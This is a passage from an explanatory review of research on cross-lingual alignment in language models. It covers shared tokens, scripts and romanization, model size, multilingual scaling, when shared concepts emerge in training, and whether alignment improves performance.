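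These results probably overstate how much real languages lose from having different scripts. Removing all overlap also separates digits, punctuation and names, which Arabic and English texts normally share. For Arabic and Chinese, the most damage came from losing the half of the shared tokens that were closest in meaning across languages, and many of those are English words that appear in the middle of Arabic or Chinese sentences. Shared tokens are also not strictly necessary for alignment. The copies of English that Schäfer and colleagues used shared no tokens, yet they aligned to some extent when one copy dominated the training data. Von Rad and colleagues' larger models aligned Arabic with English well in the later layers with hardly any shared tokens.

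### Why false friends help

Sharing tokens with different meanings surprisingly helps. One reason is that "dissimilar" here means only the lower half of a similarity ranking. In Spanish and German, many tokens in that half may still have related meanings, which would explain why sharing them worked as well as sharing those in the upper half.

Frequency offers another explanation. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained small models on about 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. They varied whether words spelled the same in both languages had one shared vector or a separate one for each language. Some of these words, such as *winter*, have the same meaning in both languages. Others are false friends, such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. When a false friend had a shared vector, the model predicted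 it more easily than a control word of similar length and frequency. People who read both languages show no such advantage for false friends. Škrjanec and colleagues traced the effect mainly to frequency, because a shared vector is trained on text from both languages. However, the models didn't separate the two meanings well, and even in the last layer, a false friend's vectors in Dutch and English sentences were similar whenever the languages shared its token.

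Frequency can explain why a model predicts *brand* more easily, but not why a skill learned in English works in Spanish. Shared tokens might help skills transfer by forcing the layers to process both languages in the same coordinate system. Zhou and colleagues found that separately trained models have similar layouts but need a rotation to match. A set of shared tokens may be enough to determine that rotation, even if some of them differ in meaning between the languages. No experiment has tested this directly, but it would explain why Kallini and colleagues found such a large difference between some overlap and none.

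### The effect depends on the task

Limisiewicz and colleagues trained models on English, Spanish, Turkish, Greek, Arabic and Chinese. One tokenizer gave each language its own sixth of the vocabulary, so identical strings in different languages had different token IDs. The other tokenizers let languages share tokens. They trained a simple classifier on each model's output vectors in one language and tested it in another. To match translations, they compared the vectors directly. The table compares the separate vocabularies with an ordinary byte-pair tokenizer (scores run from 0 to 100).

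| Task | Same script, shared tokens | Same script, separate | Different scripts, shared tokens | Different scripts, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 59.9 | 48.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 |
| Parts of speech | 40.8 | 41.9 | 25.8 | 20.1 |
| Grammatical relations | 27.0 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 12.8 |
| Matching translations | 40.7 | 28.0 | 20.9 | 12.3 |

Between languages that use the Latin alphabet, shared tokens helped considerably with names, which are usually spelled the same, and with matching translations. They hurt grammatical labelling by about one point, which Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute to tokens such as *a* that have different functions in different languages. By comparison, separate vocabularies led to losses of 11 to 13 points elsewhere.

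This doesn't really contradict Kallini and colleagues, whose tasks (judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions) depend on the meaning of whole sentences. Limisiewicz and colleagues also tested the first task and found that separate vocabularies lowered accuracy among Latin-alphabet languages from 45.2% to 37.1%. Their comparison is worse at isolating the effect of a shared vocabulary, because separate vocabularies also change how the tokenizer splits words.

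### Grammar learned in another language

In the sentence "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with the subject, "dogs", not the nearest noun, "donkey". A model trained only on sentences in which the subject is also the nearest noun has no evidence for which of the two determines the verb's form. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* to test whether models transfer an abstract rule of grammar. They first trained small models on English, German, Russian or Japanese, either with or without sentences that distinguish the two rules. They then continued training on English text without any such sentences. In this second stage they froze the model's layers, so it mostly had to learn vectors for the new tokens.

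The table shows how many percentage points the revealing sentences added to the model's accuracy in choosing the grammatical English sentence, averaged over three runs.

| First language | All overlapping tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

In the top right cell, the first and second languages are both English and differ only in their token IDs. Although the grammar is identical, almost none of the benefit carries over from the first language to the second. A thousand shared tokens are enough to restore it, but in the English case the improvement comes later in training. This fits the idea that a small number of shared tokens can connect two languages.

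Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the differences between German, Russian and Japanese partly to overlap. But the languages rank in the same order in the middle column, where each first language shares exactly 1,000 tokens with English. Grammar is a more likely reason, since Japanese has hardly any revealing sentences. All the effects are small, and even the best models chose correctly only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second, smaller test made from natural sentences showed clear transfer only from English to English. Freezing the layers also makes the task harder than ordinary training, in which a model can adjust every layer to both languages at once.

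### Romanization, phonetic spelling and ciphers

If different scripts keep a model's representations of languages apart, converting all text to one script should bring them closer. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of converting text, chosen to separate the possible causes of such an effect. Romanization spells every language in Latin letters, so languages share characters, longer tokens and, roughly, sounds. Phonetic spelling, in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), represents sounds more exactly but yields fewer shared tokens, because words like "hotel" are spelled differently in English and Spanish IPA. The third method applies a cipher to the romanized text, moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, with a different number for each language. With a shift of four, *apple* becomes *ettpi*. Languages still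 share characters, but words of common origin no longer look or sound alike.

The team trained 16 models, one for each combination of four input types and four sets of eight languages. They then trained each model on tasks in languages that were not in its original training. Averaging their results over the four language sets gives these scores for the new languages.

| Input | Finding names | Parts of speech | Whether one sentence follows from another |
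|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scripts | 67.5 | 79.1 | 57.6 |
| Cipher | 71.6 | 88.5 | 60.9 |
| Phonetic spelling | 71.5 | 88.1 | 61.0 |
| Romanization | 73.8 | 89.3 | 62.3 |

Romanization did best, but the cipher achieved 65% to 92% of the same improvement without revealing any shared words, so most of the benefit came from shared characters alone. Jung and colleagues' explanation is that their tokenizers replace unseen characters with an "unknown" placeholder, so a model can learn very little from text in a new script. Tokenizers that start from bytes, as most recent ones do, have no unknown characters. In a current model, only the difference between the cipher and romanization is likely to remain, about 1 to 2 points. Jung and colleagues link that difference to longer shared tokens, such as "ada" in Korean *kaenada* and English *Canada*. They found little or no benefit from changing the script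 of languages in the original training data.

Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, did find a benefit for such languages, using byte-level tokenizers and models that generate text. They studied four pairs of languages: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. They trained models on the same 21.7 billion words in the usual scripts, in phonetic spelling and in romanized form. On a test of recognising what a user's request is about, the smallest models averaged 69.8 with the usual scripts, 72.6 with phonetic spelling and 75.5 with romanized text. Romanization helped most for Urdu, where the score rose from 63.3 to 73.7.

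But English also rose, from 75.6 to 79.9, although romanization leaves English text unchanged, so part of the improvement must be indirect. With a single script, the 100,000 vocabulary entries no longer have to cover several sets of characters, and the corpus shrinks from 50 billion tokens to 33 billion. Text in the other languages may also have become more useful for English. If English's 4.3 points are a fair measure of these general benefits, Urdu gained about 6 points more from its new resemblance to Hindi and the other languages. Hindi, Russian and Tamil gained hardly more than English. In all four pairs, the language that presumably has less text gained more, which would be expected if it benefited from its better-resourced partner.

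Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on the usual scripts and then romanized only the text for the final task. The Hindi score fell from 71.1 to 33.5. The model had learned Hindi in Devanagari and evidently couldn't apply much of that knowledge to the same words in Latin letters.

Romanization helps less when languages have few words in common. Gaber and colleagues found that it did not help facts carry over between Arabic and English. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that similar scripts don't help either. After further training on Arabic, models improved no more in Hebrew than their earlier accuracy would predict, although both scripts run from right to left and mostly omit vowels. This result is weak evidence about shared tokens, because Arabic and Hebrew have no letters in common.

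Al Kautsar and Koto's parallel tokenizers don't depend on how words look or sound. They lowered the error rate in matching translations by about 9 points in models trained from scratch, but by only about 3 points in multilingual BERT, which had already learned several languages before it was adapted to the new vocabulary (69.3%, compared with 72.2% when it was adapted in the same way to an ordinary vocabulary). The advantage was clearer on some tasks when the researchers withheld all training examples in the language they tested. In one test of recognising emotions, the average score rose from 15.0 to 19.7, but in another, covering Ethiopian languages, it fell slightly.

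Acehnese, Oromo and Tigrinya remained apart from the other languages in these models, and script doesn't explain this either. Acehnese and Oromo use the Latin alphabet, while Tigrinya uses the Ethiopic script. Amharic also uses Ethiopic but did not remain apart. Al Kautsar and Koto attribute the separation to the small amount of text in the three languages.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss, so researchers can change the script of a text and nothing else. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features that the same sentences activate in Google's Gemma 3 models when written in each script. The two versions have nearly the same number of tokens but, according to the study, no tokens in common, so the comparison separates the effect of token overlap from that of fertility.

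In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the versions of a sentence in the two alphabets shared 65% of their combined active features, compared with 21% for unrelated sentences. In the smallest, with 270 million, they shared 50%, but unrelated sentences shared 42%. Small models are evidently bad at recognising a sentence in the other alphabet. Karne reports that changing the script alters the features less than rewording the sentence does. This holds on average and in the models with at least 4 billion parameters, but in the smallest model rewording altered the features less.

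That study used only 30 sets of sentences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 professionally translated sentences and averaged the overlap over all 62 layers of the largest model. The overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 when a sentence was translated from Serbian into Russian, a related language in the same Cyrillic alphabet. Language therefore mattered much more than script. The features come from the last token of each sentence, which is probably a full stop in both alphabets. This may raise the overlap, but it applies equally to the Serbian–Russian comparison.

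The change of script still had an effect. Karne selected features that respond to the same content in English and Russian and checked whether they also respond to it in Serbian. The features failed to respond up to 1.35 times as often when the Serbian was in Cyrillic as when it was in Latin letters. Serbian is also a favourable case, since both alphabets are in everyday use and a model's training data will contain plenty of each.

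By contrast, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that Llama and Gemma models activate largely separate sets of units for text in its usual script and for the same text romanized, with an overlap mostly below 0.3. The units for romanized text overlapped even less with those for English. In many languages, shuffling the words of a sentence changed which units were active much less than romanizing it did, so the units seem to respond more to the form of words than to grammar.

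The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond selectively to one language, which excludes features that represent meaning in many languages. Their romanized text also came from an automatic converter whose spellings would rarely have appeared in a model's training data. Their results suggest that the units that identify a language mostly respond to its script, which is compatible with both scripts leading to the same concepts.

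*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts with the Latin spellings that people actually use. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could barely distinguish the vectors for the two scripts in the early layers, but the vectors became easier to tell apart in later ones. The early-layer result is surprising because the tokens are different, and it should be checked again. The evidence for the later layers is stronger because it includes interventions on attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. When the researchers copied the output of five heads from a Devanagari prompt into a run on romanized Hindi, and kept doing so throughout the answer, the model switched to Devanagari every time. They found no similarly small group of heads that produces Latin script. Latin script, like English, seems to be the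 default, and the model needs a specific signal to write in any other script.

### How much of the gap comes from script

The study by Limisiewicz and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much token overlap contributes to the performance gap between same-script and cross-script language pairs. Without shared tokens, a model can't detect that Spanish and Turkish use the same letters, so any remaining gap must come from something else. For finding names, the gap is 26.4 points with the byte-pair tokenizer and 16.6 with separate vocabularies, so overlap would account for a little over a third of it. For matching translations, the gap shrinks from 19.8 points to 15.7, or by about a fifth. Even that estimate may be too high, since all the scores fall when the vocabularies are separate, and same-script pairs still score more than twice as high as cross-script pairs. For the two grammar tasks,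 the gap grows with separate vocabularies.

The remaining gap is probably due to relatedness, subject matter and fertility, but three Latin-script languages aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. The gap in matching translations also varies with the choice of languages. With 20 languages, the initial gap was only 0.3 to 5 points, depending on the tokenizer. Fertility is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap in transfer, given von Rad and colleagues' results.

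Script should have the greatest effect on pairs like Hindi and Urdu, which share thousands of words that the model cannot match by spelling, and where one language has much more text than the other. English and Arabic share few words. Writing them in the same alphabet would make some names recognisable, but the model would still have to learn nearly all of the correspondence between the two languages from context.

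## Model size and length of training

Differences in script seem to affect larger models less. Lindsey and colleagues ran their feature-overlap test on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model, using paragraphs that Claude had translated into French and Chinese. According to Anthropic, Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model. Its advantage was clearest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet.

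This pattern makes sense if larger models represent more of a text's meaning. English and French share many words and word parts, so even a small model can link them through spelling, but a model has to link English and Chinese almost entirely through meaning.

But the comparison can't show that size caused the difference. Anthropic has not published either model's parameter count or how much French and Chinese text it used to train them. Each model also has its own set of features, and Bogdanov and Huang raised similarity scores just by changing how they extracted features from the same model. The baseline of unrelated paragraphs does not correct for this effect.

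### Llama 3.1 at two sizes

*MEXA* provides a fairer comparison by scoring the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which use the same tokenizer. On FLORES sentences in 116 languages, the score in each language's best layer averages 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. On Bible verses in 101 languages, the averages are 0.42 and 0.66. The larger model's longer vectors are unlikely to explain its higher scores, because MEXA relies on nearest neighbours.

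The average over all layers improves less consistently, rising from 0.21 to 0.32 on the Bible but only from 0.40 to 0.41 on FLORES. The larger model has 80 layers and the smaller one 32, so the larger one has more chances of having a closely aligned layer, but such layers may also make up a smaller share of its total.

For each language, the paper lists the best layer's alignment score multiplied by the model's accuracy on an English reading test. Dividing by that accuracy recovers the alignment score to within about 0.01.

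| Language | Script | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Greek | Greek | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| Welsh | Latin | 0.86 | 0.93 | +0.07 |
| Hausa | Latin | 0.66 | 0.81 | +0.15 |
| Uyghur | Arabic | 0.33 | 0.75 | +0.42 |
| Odia | Odia | 0.21 | 0.70 | +0.49 |
| Guarani | Latin | 0.18 | 0.47 | +0.29 |
| Jinghpaw | Latin | 0.14 | 0.23 | +0.09 |
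| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopic | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.03 |

French and Greek are already close to the maximum in the smaller model, so they have little room to improve, and Greek even falls slightly. The largest gains go to languages such as Odia and Uyghur, whose alignment in the smaller model is weak but not negligible. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the gain for Odia must come from how the larger model processes the same tokens. Poor tokenization therefore doesn't rule out good alignment in a large model.

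Amharic and Tigrinya remain far behind even in larger models. Llama 3.1's tokenizer uses about nine times as many tokens per word for these two languages as for English. Jinghpaw also remains low, although it uses the Latin alphabet. The most likely reason is that the training data contains very little Jinghpaw text, but Meta has not published the amounts.

Karne's comparison of Serbian sentences written in two alphabets supports the same conclusion. Google's largest Gemma 3 model was far better than the smallest at recognising the same sentence in the other alphabet.

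Results can improve in every language without narrowing the gaps between languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5 in eleven languages as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Hindi and Japanese were the weakest languages at every size. The largest model completed 31.6% of the tasks in English on the first attempt, but only 9.2% in Hindi and 10.0% in Japanese. That model has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, while the smallest has 27 billion and uses all of them, so the range of sizes is narrower than it appears. The scores also measure only whether tasks were completed, so they can't show whether the larger models failed to align Hindi with English or failed at some later step.

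### A minimum depth

Very small models may lack a distinct shared stage. Harrasse and colleagues found no rise in shared features in the middle layers of their four-layer models (about 69 million parameters, compared with about 178 million for their 12-layer models). They suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size.

Depth is a more specific explanation. Busigin and Pinter found that models of this design take five to ten layers to rebuild a word split into tokens. Four layers therefore leave little room for separate stages of reading, processing meaning and producing output.

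However, the four-layer models were trained on simple translated stories instead of web text. Simple words need less rebuilding, and simple stories may require fewer abstract concepts. Training a four-layer model on the web text would separate the effect of depth from that of the stories.

### Why size could work in either direction

A small model has room for few features, so it saves capacity by using one feature for "large" in English, French and Chinese instead of three. Schäfer and colleagues give this explanation for why a small model shared representations between ten equal copies of English but not between two. By the same reasoning, a large model might share less, because it has room for separate features for each language.

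But sharing also takes layers and parameters, because the model has to connect the words of each language to the shared concept and turn the concept back into words. A small model that relies mostly on common word sequences has little abstract knowledge to share, so it benefits little from these connections. A large model has enough layers and parameters for them and more knowledge to share across languages.

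A rough calculation shows how these considerations interact. Suppose that a model's knowledge takes up F units of capacity, and that connecting one language to a shared store of knowledge takes W units. For k languages, separate storage costs kF and shared storage costs F + kW. Sharing is cheaper if

(k − 1)F > kW

For sharing to save space, F must be more than twice W with two languages, but only about 1.1 times W with ten. More languages therefore favour sharing, as in the experiment with ten copies. More knowledge also favours it, and larger models can store more knowledge. However, training doesn't minimise storage directly, so a model with spare capacity may not share even when sharing would save space.

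So far, measurements of Haiku, Llama and Gemma suggest that larger models share more across languages. Larger models could also store more information separately for each language, because their longer vectors have room for both shared meaning and a good deal of language-specific information. A model could do both and still get a nearly perfect MEXA score.

### How much larger a model must be for more languages

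Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated what extra languages cost. The study includes 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Researchers have long known that adding languages can worsen a model's predictions in each of them, which they call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues varied the number of languages, gave each an equal share of the text, and fitted this formula to the loss in a language:

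L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The second term is the added loss from limited capacity, which grows with each added language because its exponent φ is positive (0.11). The third term is the added loss from limited text. Its exponent ψ is negative (−0.04), so each language needs slightly less text of its own when there are more languages to learn from.

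According to the fitted formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, so each language has 32% less text than before.

If each language needed its own parameters, four times as many languages would require four times as many parameters, and φ would equal α. The model needs only 1.4 times as many, so φ is about a quarter of α, and the languages must share many parameters. These shared parameters don't necessarily represent meaning, since copying a name or closing a bracket is also useful in every language.

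Covering four times as many languages with one larger model takes almost as much computation as training four separate models of the original kind, which is a surprisingly small saving. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the larger model needs about 3.8 times as much as one original model (1.4 × 2.74), compared with 4 times for four separate models. The practical advantages are that one moderately larger model replaces four, and that each language needs less text, which matters most for languages that have little. But the formula assumes equal shares, so it can't predict the loss for a language like Occitan, with 0.003% of the data.

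The penalty for adding languages was smaller in larger models. More training text also reduced it, but less effectively. This supports the argument that a large model can cover many languages while losing less of its ability in each than a small model would.

Competition between languages is still noticeable in models with 2 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on two languages in equal parts with models trained on one, using a scale where 0 means the second language neither helps nor harms. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language, while Urdu and Pashto did worse with every partner. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so individual scores are less certain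 than the averages.

They also tested how long earlier multilingual training remains useful. For each of eight languages, they trained one model from scratch on that language alone and another from a multilingual starting point. The multilingual start was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Most languages have far less text than that. Occitan has 191 million tokens in the MrBERT corpus, about 0.1% of the lower figure, so a language like this would probably always benefit from the multilingual start.

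### When shared concepts appear

Checkpoints saved during training show when a model's abilities develop. Körner and colleagues repeated their concept-patching test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM to find out whether a model first develops separate concepts for each language and merges them later.

One experiment compared two kinds of inserted vectors. One was an average over several languages other than English, and the other came from a task in which the model copied an English word. At early checkpoints, the average worked almost as well as the English vector when the model had to answer in English, and equally well or better when it had to answer in Chinese or Russian. The average should have been useless at that stage if the model first learned separate concepts for each language, so shared concepts were present from early in training.

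They still improved later. Native speakers who classified the model's answers found that more were partly right (such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt") than completely wrong. The model got the most common English words right early in training but almost never translated some of the rarer ones correctly.

"Early" is imprecise here. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so 26 evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 150 billion tokens apart. The model could represent concepts separately for each language during the first few billion tokens, and these results would not show it.

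Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) studied this initial period in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They trained a new model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, with 50% English and 6.25% each of the other eight, and saved it every 185 million tokens. They tested it on translating single words between all 72 ordered pairs of languages.

| Training tokens | Stage of learning |
|---|---|
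| 6.7 billion | Wrongly copying a word from the prompt's examples peaks, at 34% of answers |
| 9.5 billion | The model repeats a given word correctly 94% of the time |
| About 11 billion | First correct translations between words with no tokens in common |
| 18.8 billion | Middle layers support 90% of final translation accuracy |
| 25 billion | Middle layers support 98% of final translation accuracy |
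| 37 billion | End of training, with 32% of words translated correctly |

The model thus learned to copy words before it learned to translate them, and the first translations it learned were between words that shared some tokens. Shared tokens also sometimes caused errors. When asked for the French equivalent of German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken"), the model answered *irréparable*, copying the first token and then completing it as an unrelated French word.

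To get the figures for the middle layers, the researchers placed the six middle layers of an earlier checkpoint between the lower and upper layers of the final model. When the middle layers came from a checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens or later, the combined model translated nearly as well as the final model, so most later progress must have come from the outer layers. The lower layers, for instance, became better at deciding when to copy.

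The middle layers may have been useful even earlier. Layers from different stages of training don't always work together, so a poor result at 10 billion tokens could mean that the old middle layers were incompatible with the new outer ones, even if they already contained shared concepts. The model was also still improving when training ended, so a longer run might change the middle layers further.

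If the shared middle layers form this early, a model can connect a language with little text to a representation space it has already learned from other languages. It still needs enough text in that language to learn the connection. By 18.8 billion tokens, the model had trained on about 1.2 billion tokens from each of the eight smaller languages. Occitan makes up so little of the MrBERT corpus that a model would need to train on nearly 40 trillion tokens in total to get that much Occitan. It may need less, because French and Catalan text can probably help it learn the connection.

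### Facts that spread from English

Testing a model's recall of facts during training can also show when languages begin to share what it has learned. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a model trained mostly on English text, on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. They estimated how often each fact occurred in a language by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris".

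How often a fact appeared in the training data mattered most for whether the model recalled it. By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, a level it had already reached after about 125 billion tokens. Yet the model also answered correctly on some facts that were rare in the language of the question. To identify these facts, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cut-off for each language that best separated right answers from wrong ones, then selected the facts below it that the model still got right. They found 209 in Arabic, 384 in Catalan and only 7 in English.

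They attribute most of these answers to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually common. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model already got more than 60% of them right after 20,000 training steps, or roughly 84 billion tokens. Progress then slowed or stopped. The team selected facts that the finished model knew, so accuracy on them had to increase, but the timing suggests that much of the transfer happens early.

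Some of these answers may also be guesses, because they are concentrated in categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. A model that has never connected a country with its continent in Arabic can still be right fairly often by choosing a common answer. A stronger test would add invented facts only to the English text and check when the model could answer questions about them in Arabic.

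The internal vectors provide some further support. The vectors for questions about rare facts became more similar to those for the English versions when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. But this difference was clear only after about 50,000 steps, when most of the early gains in Arabic, Greek and Korean had already happened. Closer alignment may therefore accompany successful transfer without having started it.

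### Which languages join late

In OLMo, languages written in the Latin alphabet benefited most from longer training. Accuracy in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish kept rising, while Arabic, Japanese and Korean typically levelled off before 2,000 steps, and Greek also stopped improving early. Liu and colleagues conclude that script matters more than language family, since Greek is Indo-European and Turkish is not. On the rare facts, however, Russian and Chinese also kept improving, probably because OLMo's training text contains more of them. Ukrainian followed Russian closely, which suggests it benefited from Russian text.

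In EuroLLM, Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian improved late in training, though the new training mixture used in the last tenth may have mattered more than the additional training itself. Under that mixture, Körner and colleagues found that exact translations increased while the number of synonyms stayed about the same, so the model was producing more precise words for concepts it could already partly express.

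By contrast, OLMo's accuracy on Arabic facts barely changed between 2,000 and 400,000 training steps, even though the amount of Arabic text it had processed grew about 200-fold, assuming Arabic's share of the training mixture stayed constant. For the rare facts that the model still got wrong, the vectors nevertheless kept moving closer to their English equivalents.

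## Whether closer alignment improves performance in a language

Closer alignment without better answers, as in OLMo's Arabic, is awkward for a common argument about why alignment matters:

1. A model learns many facts and skills mainly from English text.
2. Its later layers apply this knowledge to the vectors that English text produces in the middle layers.
3. If a Swahili sentence produces a similar vector, the later layers can treat it like the English sentence.
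4. Therefore, the better Swahili aligns with English, the better the model will perform in Swahili.

The third step holds only if the two vectors match in the features that the later layers use. The conclusion also assumes that nothing else, such as difficulty expressing an answer in Swahili, limits the model's performance.

### Correlations across languages

Models tend to perform better in languages that align well with English. MEXA scores, for example, have an average correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring alignment in 44 languages, using Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, each before and after instruction tuning. The best score for each model correlated at 0.68 to 0.97 with results on sorting texts by topic,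 and at 0.70 to 0.97 with accuracy on a reading test.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best of the 27 scores separately for each model and task. Ministral's correlations of about 0.97 may also depend heavily on Amharic, where it scored only about 20 out of 100 on the topic test, since a single extreme language can raise this kind of correlation considerably. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), which compares active neurons instead of vectors, also reports high correlations, but they are clearly lower for a task about knowledge shared between languages.

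Al Ali and colleagues found that each language's alignment with English predicted translation quality about as well as, or better than, the alignment between the two languages being translated. They take this as evidence that models use English as an intermediate step. However, languages that align well with English usually align well with other languages too, so the two predictors are hard to separate.

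Correlations like these could arise even if alignment does not improve performance. A language with plenty of training text gets well-organised vectors, and the model can also learn facts and skills directly from that text. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, similarity between single-language models rose with the amount of text and the quality of the models, even though no model could learn from another. If alignment and accuracy each had a correlation of 0.95 with the amount of text and no other connection, their correlation with each other would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The real correlations with the amount of text are probably lower, since the correlation between translation scores and web share was 0.86. The amount of text may therefore not explain the whole pattern, but relatedness to English and tokenization could explain some of the rest.

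### Right and wrong answers in one language

Comparing questions within a single language avoids much of this problem, because the amount of training text is the same for all of them. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and separated those it answered correctly in another language from those it got wrong in that language. For each question, they checked whether the text with a given answer was closer to its own translation than to a translation with a different answer. They also used two related scores.

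Alignment was higher for correctly answered questions in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. The comparisons are not independent, because they apply three scores to the same 11 combinations of language and test.

The team then tested for a causal effect, using 148 reading questions that the model got right in English and wrong in Italian. They copied the vector at the second-to-last token of the English prompt into the Italian run. At layer 14, this corrected 68.9% of the answers. The vector might have carried only the letter of the right option, so they also tried vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the 148 questions, only the vector from the matching question gave the right answer.

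This is good evidence that later layers can use an English vector in an Italian prompt, but weaker evidence that better alignment would have corrected the mistakes. By the second-to-last token, the model has processed the passage and all four options, so the English vector may already contain the solution. The control keeps the answer's letter the same but not its content. Italian also has far more training text than a language like Swahili.

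Several other teams have improved multilingual results by changing a model's internal computations to increase alignment, according to *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026). The paper adds that closer alignment can reduce information specific to a language or culture.

### Learning from examples in another language

Through in-context learning, a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of up to 4 billion parameters by giving them four examples in one language and a question in the same or another language. The study covered every combination of example and question languages on seven tasks, with 7 to 18 languages per task.

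Last-layer CKA between the two languages predicted accuracy much better than linguistic similarity (in grammar, ancestry or sound), which rarely predicted it at all. The strength of the correlation between CKA and accuracy varied between tasks and models. Linguistic similarity had been an important predictor in earlier studies, where researchers trained models on examples instead of putting them in the prompt.

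But CKA could predict accuracy in this comparison even if the examples' language makes no difference. The models do best when the question is in English or another language in which they are generally strong, such as Spanish, Italian or German, and those languages may also have high CKA with most others. A fairer test would keep the language of the question fixed and check whether examples in better-aligned languages lead to better answers.

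Some results suggest that examples in a more closely aligned language often don't work better. A language is perfectly aligned with itself, yet examples in the question's own language worked best in only about 24% of cases, although this is more than the roughly 9% expected by chance. English examples worked worst in about 16% of cases.

Philippy and colleagues also report that languages in which models answer questions well tend to be poor sources of examples, with a correlation of −0.93. Much of this correlation may result from how the scores are calculated. A language's score as a source excludes questions in that language, so the average for English omits the easiest questions, while the average for Telugu omits some of the hardest. If the language of the examples made no difference, the correlation on any one task would be exactly −1.

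In a separate test, the team checked whether models answered in the language the user wanted. Alignment predicted this poorly, with correlations below 0.3 for every model.

### Training a model to align languages

If closer alignment improves performance, training a model to align languages should improve its performance. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze tested this with XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter model that represents text without generating it. They further trained copies of the model on 80,000 to 100,000 translated sentence pairs in German-English, English-Kazakh, Japanese-Kazakh or Korean-Kazakh.

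The study used three training goals in every combination, which produced 28 models. The first goal pulls together the vectors of sentences that are translations of each other and pushes apart those of unrelated sentences. The second does something similar for tokens. The third is XLM-R's ordinary task of filling in hidden words.

The researchers then used only English examples to teach each model to label parts of speech or sort sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages. In one version they adjusted the whole model, and in the other they trained only a final layer on top, which left the aligned vectors unchanged. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with XLM-R without the extra alignment training. Each range covers the four language pairs.

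| Training goal | Parts of speech, final layer only | Parts of speech, whole model | Topics, final layer only | Topics, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sentences | +1 to +4 | +1 to +2 | +10 to +15 | −1 to 0 |
| Matching tokens | −9 to +1 | −3 to +1 | −20 to −6 | −4 to −2 |
| Filling in hidden words | +6 to +10 | −2 to +2 | −4 to +2 | 0 to +1 |
| All three | −4 to −1 | 0 to +4 | +10 to +13 | −1 to +1 |

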